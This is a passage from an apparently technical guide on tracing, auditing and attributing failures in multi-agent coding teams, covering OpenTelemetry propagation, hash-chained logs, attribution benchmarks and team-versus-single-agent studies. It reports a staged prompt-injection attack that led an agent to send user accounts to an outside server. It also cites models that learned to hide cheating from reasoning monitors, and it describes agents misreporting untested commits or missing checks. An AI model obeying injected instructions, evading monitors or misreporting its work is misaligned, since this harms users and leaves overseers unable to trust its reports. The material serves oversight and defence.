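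When the lead assigns the test, its harness opens a span for `send_message` and adds the `traceparent` line to the message, outside the text the model writes. The tester's harness reads the line and opens an `invoke_agent` span with the same trace identifier and the lead's span as its parent, so neither model has to copy anything. Docker's agent software passes the line along in the same format, so model calls, tool calls and handoffs to subagents form one tree.

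If the harnesses leave the line out, each agent turn starts a trace of its own, and the tree falls into six pieces:

```text
trace 1   invoke_agent lead          10:00
trace 2   invoke_agent tester        10:01
trace 3   invoke_agent implementer   10:06
trace 4   invoke_agent tester        10:14
trace 5   invoke_agent reviewer      10:14
trace 6   invoke_agent lead          10:20
```

All the model calls and token counts are still recorded, and with only one job running, a patient reader could put them in order by time. But if a second team is working on another bug that morning, the times no longer show which tester's message prompted which implementer's work.

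A shared job number solves part of this. The monitoring company Honeycomb, for example, groups traces that have the same `gen_ai.conversation.id` and asks developers to give each agent in a team a unique name. Grouping would put the six pieces on one screen, but it wouldn't restore the parent links. The four sessions may also have four different conversation identifiers, so the date-fix team needs a separate job number that all four sessions share.

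The line can also get lost elsewhere. A harness that resumes a session after a crash has to find the old trace identifier in the session log, or the rest of the run will look like a new job. Programs started by a shell command can join the trace only if the harness passes the line to them. The obvious way is to use an environment variable, but in 2026 OpenTelemetry was still asking developers to help stabilise that method.

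### Four places to record

The harness is the natural place to record a trace because it has the assignment, the agent's name, each tool call and the permission decision. But once it sends a command to the sandbox, it gets back only what the command prints and whether it succeeded.

Suppose one of the project's libraries contains malicious code, which runs when the tester calls `make test`. The code reads a configuration file and tries to send it to an unknown server. Each recording point captures a different part of this:

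| Recording point | What it can capture | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The command `make test`, its output and duration, and the tester's name | The programs that the command started |
| Gateway for model calls | The model's request for the command, and the output that the model received | Whether and when the command really ran |
| Tool proxy | The attempt to reach the unknown server, and which sandbox it came from | The command behind the attempt, and everything that stays inside the sandbox |
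| Operating system | The processes, the file they opened and the attempted connection | The assignment and the agent's role, unless it can also read the model traffic |

A gateway passes agents' requests to the model provider, so it works with any harness that sends its calls through the gateway. Without a shared trace, it records an eight-step run as eight unrelated requests, a problem that Grepture's *OpenTelemetry Export* set out to fix. Grepture's gateway also creates an `execute_tool` span for each tool call it finds in the traffic. This span is weaker evidence that a command ran than a span from the harness, because the permission rules can refuse a command after the model requests it. The refusal appears only in the next request to the model, as the result of the call.

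The date-fix team's proxy already logs every outgoing request. Git and most test programs don't send a `traceparent` header, so the company has to match log entries to the trace by sandbox and time. A server for MCP tools can make this matching easier. In Apollo GraphQL's *OpenTelemetry Integration*, all spans of one request share a trace identifier, which the server passes on to the services behind it. Log lines that the server writes outside a span have no identifier.

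*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records agent activity in the operating system using eBPF, a technology that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the Linux kernel. Some of these programs read the conversation with the model while the encryption library has it in plain text. Others record new processes, opened files and network connections. AgentSight links a model's reply to later actions by tracking which process started which, checking what happens within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and searching for file names or commands that appear in both. A second model then checks the combined record for suspicious sequences.

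Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead is 2.9%, which is the basis for the paper's claim of less than 3%. The paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, and a model's response time can easily differ by a second from one run to the next. So the test supports the claim that the overhead is small, but not a figure as precise as 2.9%.

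There is less evidence that AgentSight catches attacks. In a staged attack, a project's README directed the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model rated the sequence as an attack with high confidence. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often that model raises false alarms on ordinary work.

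AgentSight suits a laptop, where the harness and its commands share a kernel. The date-fix team's harnesses run outside the sandboxes, so a recorder inside a sandbox would see no model traffic, and no chain of processes would connect the two machines. A recorder on the host wouldn't help much, because each microVM's own kernel handles the tests' system calls. To record those calls, the company would have to run a recorder inside each microVM, where an attacker who took over the microVM could turn it off. But only this recorder would show that a library's code, not the test runner, opened the configuration file.

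### Sampling and lost spans

Companies that trace busy web services often keep only a sample of the traces. In Apollo GraphQL's *Router Tracing*, a setting of 0.1 keeps 10% of requests. By default, the router follows the caller's decision on whether to keep a trace, so that the trace doesn't break off halfway. If the date-fix team's four harnesses each kept 10% of jobs independently, all four would keep the same job for only one in every 10,000 jobs ($0.1^4$). If the other three followed the lead's decision, the company would have a complete trace for one in every ten jobs.

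If a company kept traces for only one job in ten, it would probably discard the trace that somebody needs to investigate. Four agents produce far fewer spans than a busy website, so a company running four agents can keep them all. A company with many thousands of jobs a day could wait until each job ends and then keep the traces of jobs that had an error, a refused tool call or an unusually high cost.

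Apollo suggests that operators may want to ignore the caller's decision about whether to record a trace if the router is open to the internet. The same caution applies to requests from a sandbox, because code there could change the last digits of the `traceparent` line to mean "not recording". The proxy should therefore log every request, whatever those digits are.

Traces can have gaps even without sampling, because tracing software usually collects spans in a queue and sends them in batches. In the sample configuration in Apollo GraphQL's *OpenTelemetry Protocol (OTLP) exporter*, the queue holds up to 2,048 spans and each batch up to 512. When the queue is full, Apollo's router drops spans and records the errors in a counter that operators can monitor. A missing span is therefore weak evidence that a call didn't happen. The session log is better evidence if the harness waits for each event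 to be saved.

### Secrets and personal data

OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and sensitive. It also makes the arguments and results of tool calls optional. A default trace therefore shows both `make test` and `git clean -fd && make test` as a call to the shell tool with a duration and no error, even though the second command deletes the implementer's untracked file. The defaults are enough for finding slow or expensive steps, but auditors also need the instructions, inputs, outputs, and tool-call arguments and results.

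When a company records content in its traces, a single file read can put several copies of a secret in a trace. Suppose the file that the implementer reads after model call 5 contains a database password. The trace then holds three copies of the password, one in the result of `read_file` and one each in the inputs of model calls 6 and 7, because the harness sends the history with each call.

The repetition also takes up storage space. At roughly four characters per token, this job's inputs total about 0.7 MB. That is small, but 10,000 such jobs a day would add about 7 GB daily, much of it repeated text.

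For production systems where volume or sensitive data is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content of calls separately and putting only a reference on the span. A company can then let many developers see timings and costs but only a few read the prompts, and it can delete the content sooner than the traces. Tracing tools may also offer a hook that can change the content before it leaves the machine. Redaction belongs in this hook, because a filter in the trace viewer acts only after any passwords in the content have left the machine.

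Products differ in how finely they let users choose what content to record. Anthropic's Claude Code, whose trace export is in beta, has separate switches for prompts, tool details and tool content. The agent software OpenClaw records only the classes of content the user selects, and it shortens and redacts them.

Redaction usually works by matching patterns, so it finds access tokens with a fixed format but can miss a password that is an ordinary word or a customer's name in the middle of a sentence. It can also remove too much. A filter that deletes dates in case they are dates of birth would delete `03/04/2026`, the only evidence of this bug. For names, a compromise is to always replace the same name with the same placeholder, such as `customer_17`, so that a developer can still see when two records concern the same person. Keeping such data away from the agents is safer still, by leaving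 credentials in the vault and giving the tester invented bookings.

```yaml
traces:
  format:      OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions, one fixed version, noted in each trace
  recorded_by: each harness; the proxy's log and a recorder in each microVM fill the gaps
  identifier:  added to every message by the sending harness, outside the model's text
  own_fields:  job number, harness version, permission decision, commit
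  sampling:    none; keep every job
  content:     redacted in the harness, then kept in a separate store with few readers
  deletion:    content after 30 days, spans after a year
```

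## Can a trace show who caused a failure?

The date-fix team now records every model call and tool call. If the team opens a pull request with a wrong fix, a developer can search the trace for the agent, or the part of the platform, that caused the failure. How much the developer can learn depends on four properties of the trace. It is complete if it includes every relevant event, and unaltered if nobody has changed it since the platform wrote it. It is attributable if it identifies the agent or program that produced each event, and intelligible if a person can follow it in a reasonable time.

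| Property | A design that supports it | A way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The harness saves each tool call before running it and each result before continuing | A program that the tests start acts without the harness detecting it |
| Unaltered | Append-only storage with a hash chain | Someone who controls the whole log rewrites it |
| Attributable | Each harness adds its agent's identity to every event | A fault in another company's software looks like the agent's mistake |
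| Intelligible | Linked spans, and a summary that cites the original events | The summary omits the event that mattered |

*AgentLens* (2026), which reviews coding agents' runs as well as scoring them, gives an example of failures mistakenly attributed to a model. Kimi K2.6 looked like a weak coding agent because it came last in one ranking. The review of its tool calls found that most of the failures occurred because OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to models, mishandled the calls' arguments. The agent used its tools successfully once the arguments arrived in the right form.

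People often need a summary to read a long trace. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a system of three agents that condense traces, diagnose problems and write a report. The report's quality depends on the models that write it, particularly for complex coding tasks, so a developer should be able to find the event in the trace that supports each statement.

### Append-only logs and hash chains

The date-fix team's session log is already out of the agents' reach, so injected text can't lead an agent to delete the evidence. To make the log append-only, its store should let the harnesses add events but not edit or delete them. An administrator may still be able to change the underlying files.

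A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing one character of the text gives a different hash, and with a good function nobody can in practice find two texts with the same one. In a chain, each hash covers the new event and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the event with number $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ means that the two texts are joined. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones:

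| No. | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tester runs the full suite on commit `9c20`; it passes | `0000` | `5b1e` |
| 2 | Reviewer approves commit `d07f` | `5b1e` | `c48a` |
| 3 | Lead opens a pull request with `d07f` | `c48a` | `27f3` |

Suppose someone later changes `9c20` to `d07f` in the first event to hide that nobody tested the final version. The first event's hash becomes, say, `e913`, which no longer matches the `5b1e` stored with the second event. Replacing `5b1e` with `e913` changes the second event's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored with the third event, and so on to the end of the log.

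Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash, so the platform has to regularly copy the latest hash somewhere that person can't write. If a copy of `27f3` is stored there, a forged log will end in a different hash. The copy also makes it possible to detect that someone deleted the last event, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log. If the tester ran the suite a second time and its harness crashed before recording the run, the three events above would still form a valid chain. A valid chain also doesn't show that the reports in it are true. To find missing events, the company has to compare the log with records from other sources, such as the proxy's log, GitHub's push history or the model provider's bill. If the provider charged for 13 model calls and the log contains 12, the log is missing a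 call.

The team plans to delete recorded content after 30 days, and nobody can recompute a hash from deleted content. Since the team already stores the content separately, the chained event needs only a hash of it, so the chain can still be checked after the deletion. If the content is short, such as a customer's name, an attacker could hash a list of likely names and look for a match. The platform should therefore add a long random value to the content before hashing it, and delete that value along with the content.

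### A wrong fix that the reviewer approved

Suppose the company has the tester send its results to the reviewer as well as the lead. The implementer's corrected fix, `d07f`, accepts region codes in lower case but now reads American dates as day first. The tester gets the message about `d07f` and runs the full suite without fetching the new commit. The suite passes on the old commit, `9c20`, and the tester reports that `d07f` passes. The reviewer reads the change and approves it, and the lead opens the pull request.

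The team requires the test result and the approval to name the same commit. This rule doesn't help here, because the tester's model wrote the wrong commit into its message.

| Question | Evidence | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Which commit did the tester test? | The workspace was at `9c20` when the suite ran | Yes, if the harness recorded the workspace's commit |
| Was the tester's message false? | It names `d07f` | Yes |
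| Did the reviewer get the message before approving? | It is in the input of the model call that approved the fix | Yes, if the trace includes inputs |
| Did the reviewer run the tests? | The trace has no call to `run_tests` | Yes, if the record is complete |
| Would the suite have caught the fault? | A developer runs it on `d07f`, and it fails | Yes, but only through a new test |
| Did the message cause the approval? | The order of events fits | No |
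| Which agent was responsible? | All three made a mistake | No |

Even a perfect trace cannot settle the last question, because the answer depends on what "responsible" means. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which here is the implementer's faulty edit. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, attribute the failure to a later point if a later agent has the job of catching the mistake and misses it. The reviewer was the last agent with that job, so by this definition its approval caused the failure.

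*ASCon* (2026) avoids the choice by allowing several faulty agents in one failure, each with its own steps and types of error, which suits this case better. For preventing a repeat, though, the most useful cause to identify is in the platform, which let a model fill in the commit ID. If the harness reads the commit ID from the workspace and adds it to the test result, the same mistake by the tester can't mislead anyone.

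### Replaying a run and running it again

Running the whole job again may not show whether the false message led to the approval, because the second run may differ from the first even if the developer changes nothing. Models usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates. The provider may have put a newer model behind the same name. The bug report may have new comments, and the package mirror may have a new version of a library.

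Replay with recorded responses avoids these differences. The harness runs again, but it gets each model or tool response from the log instead of making the call. If the harness hasn't changed, this reproduces the original sequence without paying for a model call or pushing anything to GitHub. Replay is also a good test of the harness. If a new version refuses a call the old one allowed, its rules must be different. But replay can't show how the reviewer would have reacted to a correct message, because the log contains only the reviewer's response to the false one.

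The developer can combine the two methods. The harness replays the log up to the reviewer's turn, with the reviewer's sandbox restored to match. The developer then corrects the tester's message and lets the model respond afresh. One attempt would prove little, so the developer runs the reviewer's turn, say, ten times with the false message and ten times with the correct one. If the reviewer approves nine times with the false message and twice with the correct one, the message clearly makes a difference. Even so, the reviewer might have approved in the original run without the false message.

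Some failures have no single decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. They replayed 596 failed runs to look for the first action in each after which the task could no longer succeed. Only 66 runs (11%) had one. Most failures were omissions, where the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while the task was still possible.

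### How well models find the cause

Zhang and colleagues published the first benchmark for this problem, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and an algorithm had assembled most of those systems. The agents were answering general research questions, not writing code. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. They needed 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

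The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. It was best at finding the agent that caused the failure when it saw the whole log at once, with 53.5% correct. Showing it the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step, with 14.2% correct, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

The methods were more useful when applied to many failures together. On the logs from one hand-built system, all three correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures. A company could use such a tool to decide which role to improve first, even if it can't trust the tool's answer for a single job.

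Later work improved on these results:

| Study | Failures | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025, best method for each column | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026, agents' outputs only | 220 | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026, full traces | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026, full traces and reruns | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
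| Liao and colleagues, 2026, runs of up to 10 steps | 126 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026, runs of 5 to 130 steps | 58 | 74.1% | 32.8% |

Chen and colleagues' main finding is that recording what each agent read makes failures easier to diagnose. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not what it had read, and they estimate that a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of its cases. They collected 220 new failures with full inputs, including 44 from a coding agent on SWE-bench tasks. The diagnosing model found the right step nearly twice as often when it had the inputs and the description of the system. Rerunning the job from suspected steps added only three percentage points. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave the agents' inputs out by default.

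The scores in the table for Chen and colleagues come from tests in which the diagnosing model also had the correct answer to the task. A team investigating a live failure often doesn't have that answer. Without it, the model found the right step in 26.1% of cases from full traces.

In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested a better method on Who&When, still using GPT-4o and without giving it the correct answers. Their system works backwards from the failure through the steps that supplied information to it, marking where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves. It then selects up to four suspects and asks the model whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. Under the same conditions, Zhang and colleagues' best methods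 had found the step responsible for the failure in 16.6% of the short runs and 8.8% of the long ones. Three newer open-weight models did worse than GPT-4o in the same system, so the improvement came from the method.

The other 2025 benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), is closer to what the date-fix team records. It contains 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format, 31 of them from a coding agent, in which experts marked 841 errors. A model has to find every error, not just the decisive one, and name its span and type. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18% of the errors in the research traces and 5% in the coding traces. The coding traces averaged about 600,000 tokens, too long for three of the eight models to read.

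Sauron, a system presented by Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), beat TRAIL's own judge on all three of the benchmark's measures. TRAIL scores from different papers may not be comparable, however, because papers define location accuracy differently. Sanayei and colleagues define it as the share of the marked errors that a system finds, while *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the share of a system's reported errors that are correct. A system that reports a single error and gets it right would score 100% by the second definition.

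Finding errors in long traces remains hard. In *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, 45.0% of the steps GPT-5 flagged were relevant to the failure. Claude Sonnet 4 found 54.9% of the relevant steps, more than GPT-5, but also flagged more irrelevant ones. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.4 running in Claude Code found the first error in 17.5% of research agents' traces.

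Some high scores are less impressive than they look, because a rule that always picks the same step can also score high. On Naagarajan and Streif's data, always picking the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time, largely because the labels for omissions mark the step where the agent gave up. On the failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, this rule did hardly better than chance. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), always picking the first step is right in 68.1% of 116 traces.

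The model trained in *RecordRoute* (2026) found the exact step that caused the failure in 82% of cases on kinds of task it hadn't seen in training, and beat the last-step rule on all 16 benchmarks. On unfamiliar agent frameworks, it found the step in 49.0% of failures, compared with 49.4% for the last-step rule. A company should therefore compare any diagnosis tool with such a rule on its own traces before paying for it.

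Models do much better when the question is specific. Sauron checks one stated requirement at a time, such as whether an agent consulted a certain account before reporting a total. One model searches the trace and the final files for evidence, and a separate check compares each claim with its source before accepting it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of the unmet requirements in 100 runs by a personal assistant, and 94% of the failures it reported were real. In a second test on 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs, it detected 97% of the planted faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean runs.

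For the date-fix team, ordinary code can check whether the test suite ran on the commit that the reviewer approved. Determining who caused the wrong fix is harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends keeping people involved in deciding the cause of a failure. The 2026 results still support that advice, although a model can save the person time by suggesting where to look.

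### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the reviewer's model wrote that the full suite passes, so it only needs to check the region codes. That reasoning suggests that the tester's message influenced the approval. It also shows the reviewer's stated intention, which a list of tool calls doesn't include.

If a reviewing agent approves a fix and cites passing tests reported in a message, its explanation doesn't prove that the message caused the approval. Everything in the context can affect what a model does next, and the model may not mention all of it. It might have approved the fix without the message and cited the tests only because reviewers usually do. Repeating the turn with a corrected message is a better test than reading the explanation more closely.

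The trace may not contain the agent's original reasoning. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), which studies how coding agents build games, notes that providers of frontier models generally don't release it, so its analysis relies on summaries, visible output, tool calls and code edits.

Training can make the reasoning less reliable. Sanayei and colleagues cite research in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide evidence of cheating. They conclude that a verifier can't rely on an agent's own account. In one of their examples, the agent reported only that it had updated a spending report, so nobody could have detected from its message that the report contained an error. The report gave $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent had retrieved came to $1,832.48.

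Agents also explain bugs with more confidence than their evidence justifies. The reviews in *AgentLens* criticised GPT-5.5 more often than Claude Opus 4.7 for claiming a root cause without support and for marking a task done without reproducing the failure.

A model's inputs are more valuable to store than its reasoning if a company has to choose. Chen and colleagues argue that the important gap in older logs is the lack of each agent's inputs, not the lack of its reasoning. When they removed the inputs from their traces, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 30% to 19%.

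### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

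Coding agents don't normally fall into either group, and repairing a booking service isn't a listed use. An agent platform could become high-risk if a company used it to evaluate its programmers' performance, because the list includes monitoring workers. In that case, keeping content for only 30 days, as the team plans, might be too short.

The date-fix team has practical reasons to keep a good record anyway, so it adds these entries:

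```yaml
traces:
  # the other entries stay as before
  storage:       append-only; harnesses can add events but not edit or delete them
  hash_chain:    one per job; a second service keeps a copy of the latest hash
  inputs:        the exact input of every model call, in the separate content store
  tested_commit: the harness reads it from the workspace, never from a message
  cross_check:   compare the log with the proxy's log and the provider's bill
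  diagnosis:     a model may suggest causes; a person decides
```

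## Do teams of agents write code more reliably than one agent?

The date-fix job has five dependent steps, from writing the test to opening the pull request, and it succeeds only if all five do. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, about 77% of jobs succeed ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$). If a checker catches and repairs four in five errors, each step fails 1% of the time instead of 5%, and about 95% of jobs succeed ($0.99^5 \approx 0.95$).

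That is a good argument for a team, but it assumes that errors are independent. Errors can be related in two ways, with opposite effects. If errors in different steps tend to occur in the same jobs, perhaps because some bug reports are confusing, more jobs succeed than the calculation predicts. In the extreme case, every error falls in the same 5% of jobs, and the other 95% succeed without a checker.

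Fewer jobs succeed if the reviewer tends to miss the same errors that the implementer makes. When both agents run on the same model, they share training data and will often make the same assumptions. For example, both might assume that an account without a region belongs to an American. Two different models can still both fail if they read the same false statement in the bug report.

A team also adds new ways to fail, because a checker can spoil correct work and a handoff can lose information:

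| Assumption | Jobs that succeed |
|---|---|
| No checker | 77% |
| The checker repairs four errors in five | 95% |
| The checker repairs four errors in five but spoils 1% of correct steps | 91% |
| The checker repairs four errors in five, but each of four handoffs fails 2% of the time | 88% |
| The checker repairs only two errors in five, because it shares the worker's blind spots | 86% |

All these rates are invented, so whether a real team beats one agent is a question for experiments.

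### One agent and four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the largest of these comparisons. They gave the same tools and task prompts to one agent and to four kinds of team. In an independent team, several agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them. A centralised team has a lead that assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, all the agents discuss the task in rounds. A hybrid team has a lead and some direct messages between members. The experiment covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations. These are the average success rates on three of the benchmarks:

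| Design | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Finance Agent (analysing companies) | PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent team | 44.4% | About 55% | 17.0% |
| Centralised team | 50.6% | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Decentralised team | 49.4% | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Hybrid team | 51.1% | 60.4% | 34.6% |

The traces suggest that results differ so much between benchmarks because tasks vary in how well they split into independent parts. For a financial question, one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings. Crafting an object in Minecraft, however, may take three steps in a fixed order. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which a single lookup would have supplied, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

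On software repair, no team design beat the single agent, but the differences are small. Eight models tried the same 20 tasks with each design, making 160 attempts per design. The hybrid team succeeded on about two fewer attempts than the single agent. The independent team succeeded on about 12 fewer, which is more likely to reflect a real difference. Results were mixed on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The single agent solved 34.4%, the independent team 35.0% and the centralised team 27.8%.

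The teams and the single agent may not have had equal budgets. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. But they also report that the single agent and the centralised team succeeded almost equally often across all the benchmarks (46.6% and 46.3%), while the single agent had 67.7 successes per thousand tokens and the team had 21.5. With equal token use, those two efficiency figures would be nearly the same, so the centralised team seems to have used about three times as many tokens.

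The study's most statistically robust finding is that extra agents help less when one agent already does well. Above a single-agent success rate of about 45%, teams tended to do worse. The gains shrink partly because an agent that solves nine tasks in ten leaves a team little to add, but this doesn't explain why teams sometimes do worse than one agent. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.5 already solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified, so by this rule an ordinary bug fix is a poor candidate for a team.

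### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on token use in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They don't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because a single agent already fails more than half the tasks. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. For centralised teams the ratio is almost exactly 1. A lead agent that checks results does seem to contain errors, but the effect is far smaller than one would expect from comparing 17.2 with 4.4.

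In the same study, teams in which members or a lead checked the others' work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer on the financial tasks. These figures come from work outside coding, so they are only a rough guide to how much checking helps coding teams. If a checker in the five-step job caught 22.7% of errors, about 82% of jobs would succeed, well below the 95% in the opening calculation.

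Mixing models didn't fix this. Among 13 mixed teams that searched the web for answers, those with a lead scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams built entirely on the stronger model. Mixed teams without a lead scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. These tests mixed models among workers, so they don't settle whether a reviewer from another vendor would catch more bugs.

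The date-fix team is closest to the hybrid design, which had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages or two agents taking the same task. In the study's classification, these failures made up 12.4% of errors for hybrid teams and 1.8% for centralised teams. Kim and colleagues attribute them to the hybrid's complex message rules. This supports the date-fix team's fixed task order and narrow message formats.

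Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. The number of model turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, results peaked at seven agents and then declined. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents, but total token use, which the company pays for, kept rising with every agent added.

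### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding teams more directly. Each of its 652 tasks is to add two features to the same open-source project. In the team condition, two agents build one feature each in separate containers and can send each other free-text messages. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features.

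Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent doing the work of both. Pairs weren't limited to fewer actions than the single agent. Each agent could take up to 100, so a pair could take up to 200, and raising the limit didn't improve results. Khatua and colleagues didn't match token use between pairs and single agents.

Letting agents send messages did not significantly change their success rate, even though they spent up to 20% of their steps on messaging. It did reduce merge conflicts. When an agent stated its plan in the first turn, 29.4% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The agents were reasonably good at agreeing on who would edit which lines, but much worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines without overlap but never discussed the values their code should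 use, and the merged program failed.

The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42%, an agent had been told its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. For example, one agent reported adding a check at certain lines, but the check was missing after the merge. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as a direct question that got no answer.

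In a smaller test on 46 tasks, pairs of agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, teams of three 46.5% and teams of four 30.0%. Each extra agent presumably added another feature that had to work, which would lower the success rate even without coordination problems. If features succeeded independently, the pairs' result would imply about 57% for teams of three and 47% for teams of four. The actual teams did worse, which suggests that coordinating more agents also caused failures.

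CooperBench is designed to be hard for teams. In 77% of its tasks, the reference solutions conflict with each other, and the agents have no lead, can't see each other's branches and can't repair the merged code. Most platforms would lift at least some of these restrictions. In the date-fix team, the implementer can fetch the tester's branch, and the harness checks that a named commit exists before it closes a task. That would expose a missing change like the one described above, but not a disagreement about what the change should do.

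The strongest models in the two studies were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Kim and colleagues also checked their predictions on newer models, but only for web research. The success rates in both studies therefore shouldn't be read as estimates for the models of late 2026, which are much better at programming but not necessarily at working together.

### Which failures can a platform prevent?

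The best-known study of how teams of agents fail is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They used grounded theory, which means they read the material first and derived their categories from it. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), expert annotators labelled traces from 150 tasks in five open-source frameworks for the first version. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the collection has since grown to more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven frameworks, including AutoGen.

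The labellers agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the labellers agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected if they had labelled at random in the same proportions. If they would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agreed in 94% of cases. High agreement shows that the definitions are clear, but not that fixing the labelled fault would have made the run succeed, which is harder to establish from a trace.

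MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, across more than 200 traces, 41.8% of failures were problems with the specification or design of the system, 36.9% were misalignment between agents and 21.3% were faulty checking of the result. Misalignment here means that agents work at cross purposes, not that they pursue goals of their own. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often teams fail or whether one agent would have done better.

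Infrastructure can deal with some of these failures almost completely, and with others hardly at all. The names in the first column follow *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to its own agents, and the other two columns apply them to a coding team:

| Failure | What the platform can do | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of conversation history | Keep a session log and reload it | Looking up the right part |
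| Acting outside the assigned role | Refuse tools that the role doesn't need | Doing the role well |
| Repeating the same step | Detect identical calls and stop the run | Finding another approach |
| Stopping too early | Require a commit and a test result before closing a task | Finishing the work |
| Missing or incomplete verification | Run the full suite automatically | Writing tests that cover the fault |
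| Incorrect verification | Attach the real test output and commit | Judging whether the tests are good enough |
| Ignoring another agent's input | Put the message into the next model call | Acting on it |
| Not asking for clarification | Provide a channel for questions | Recognising that something is unclear |
| Actions that contradict the agent's reasoning | Record both | Nearly everything |

In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, the most common of these failures was repeating a step (15.7%), which a platform can easily stop. Another 13.2% were actions that contradicted the agent's reasoning, which a platform can do little about. These shares would differ in another system.

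Faulty checking is the smallest of MAST's groups, at 21.3% of failures, but better checks, such as a required test run, could probably catch a larger share. If an implementer misunderstands the task, for example, the failure counts as a specification problem, even though a good test could have caught it before the pull request.

Cemri and colleagues also tried clearer role descriptions and better orchestration, but found these weren't enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* quotes them as arguing that better models won't be enough either, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organisation. Cursor's experience supports this argument.

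### A compiler and a browser

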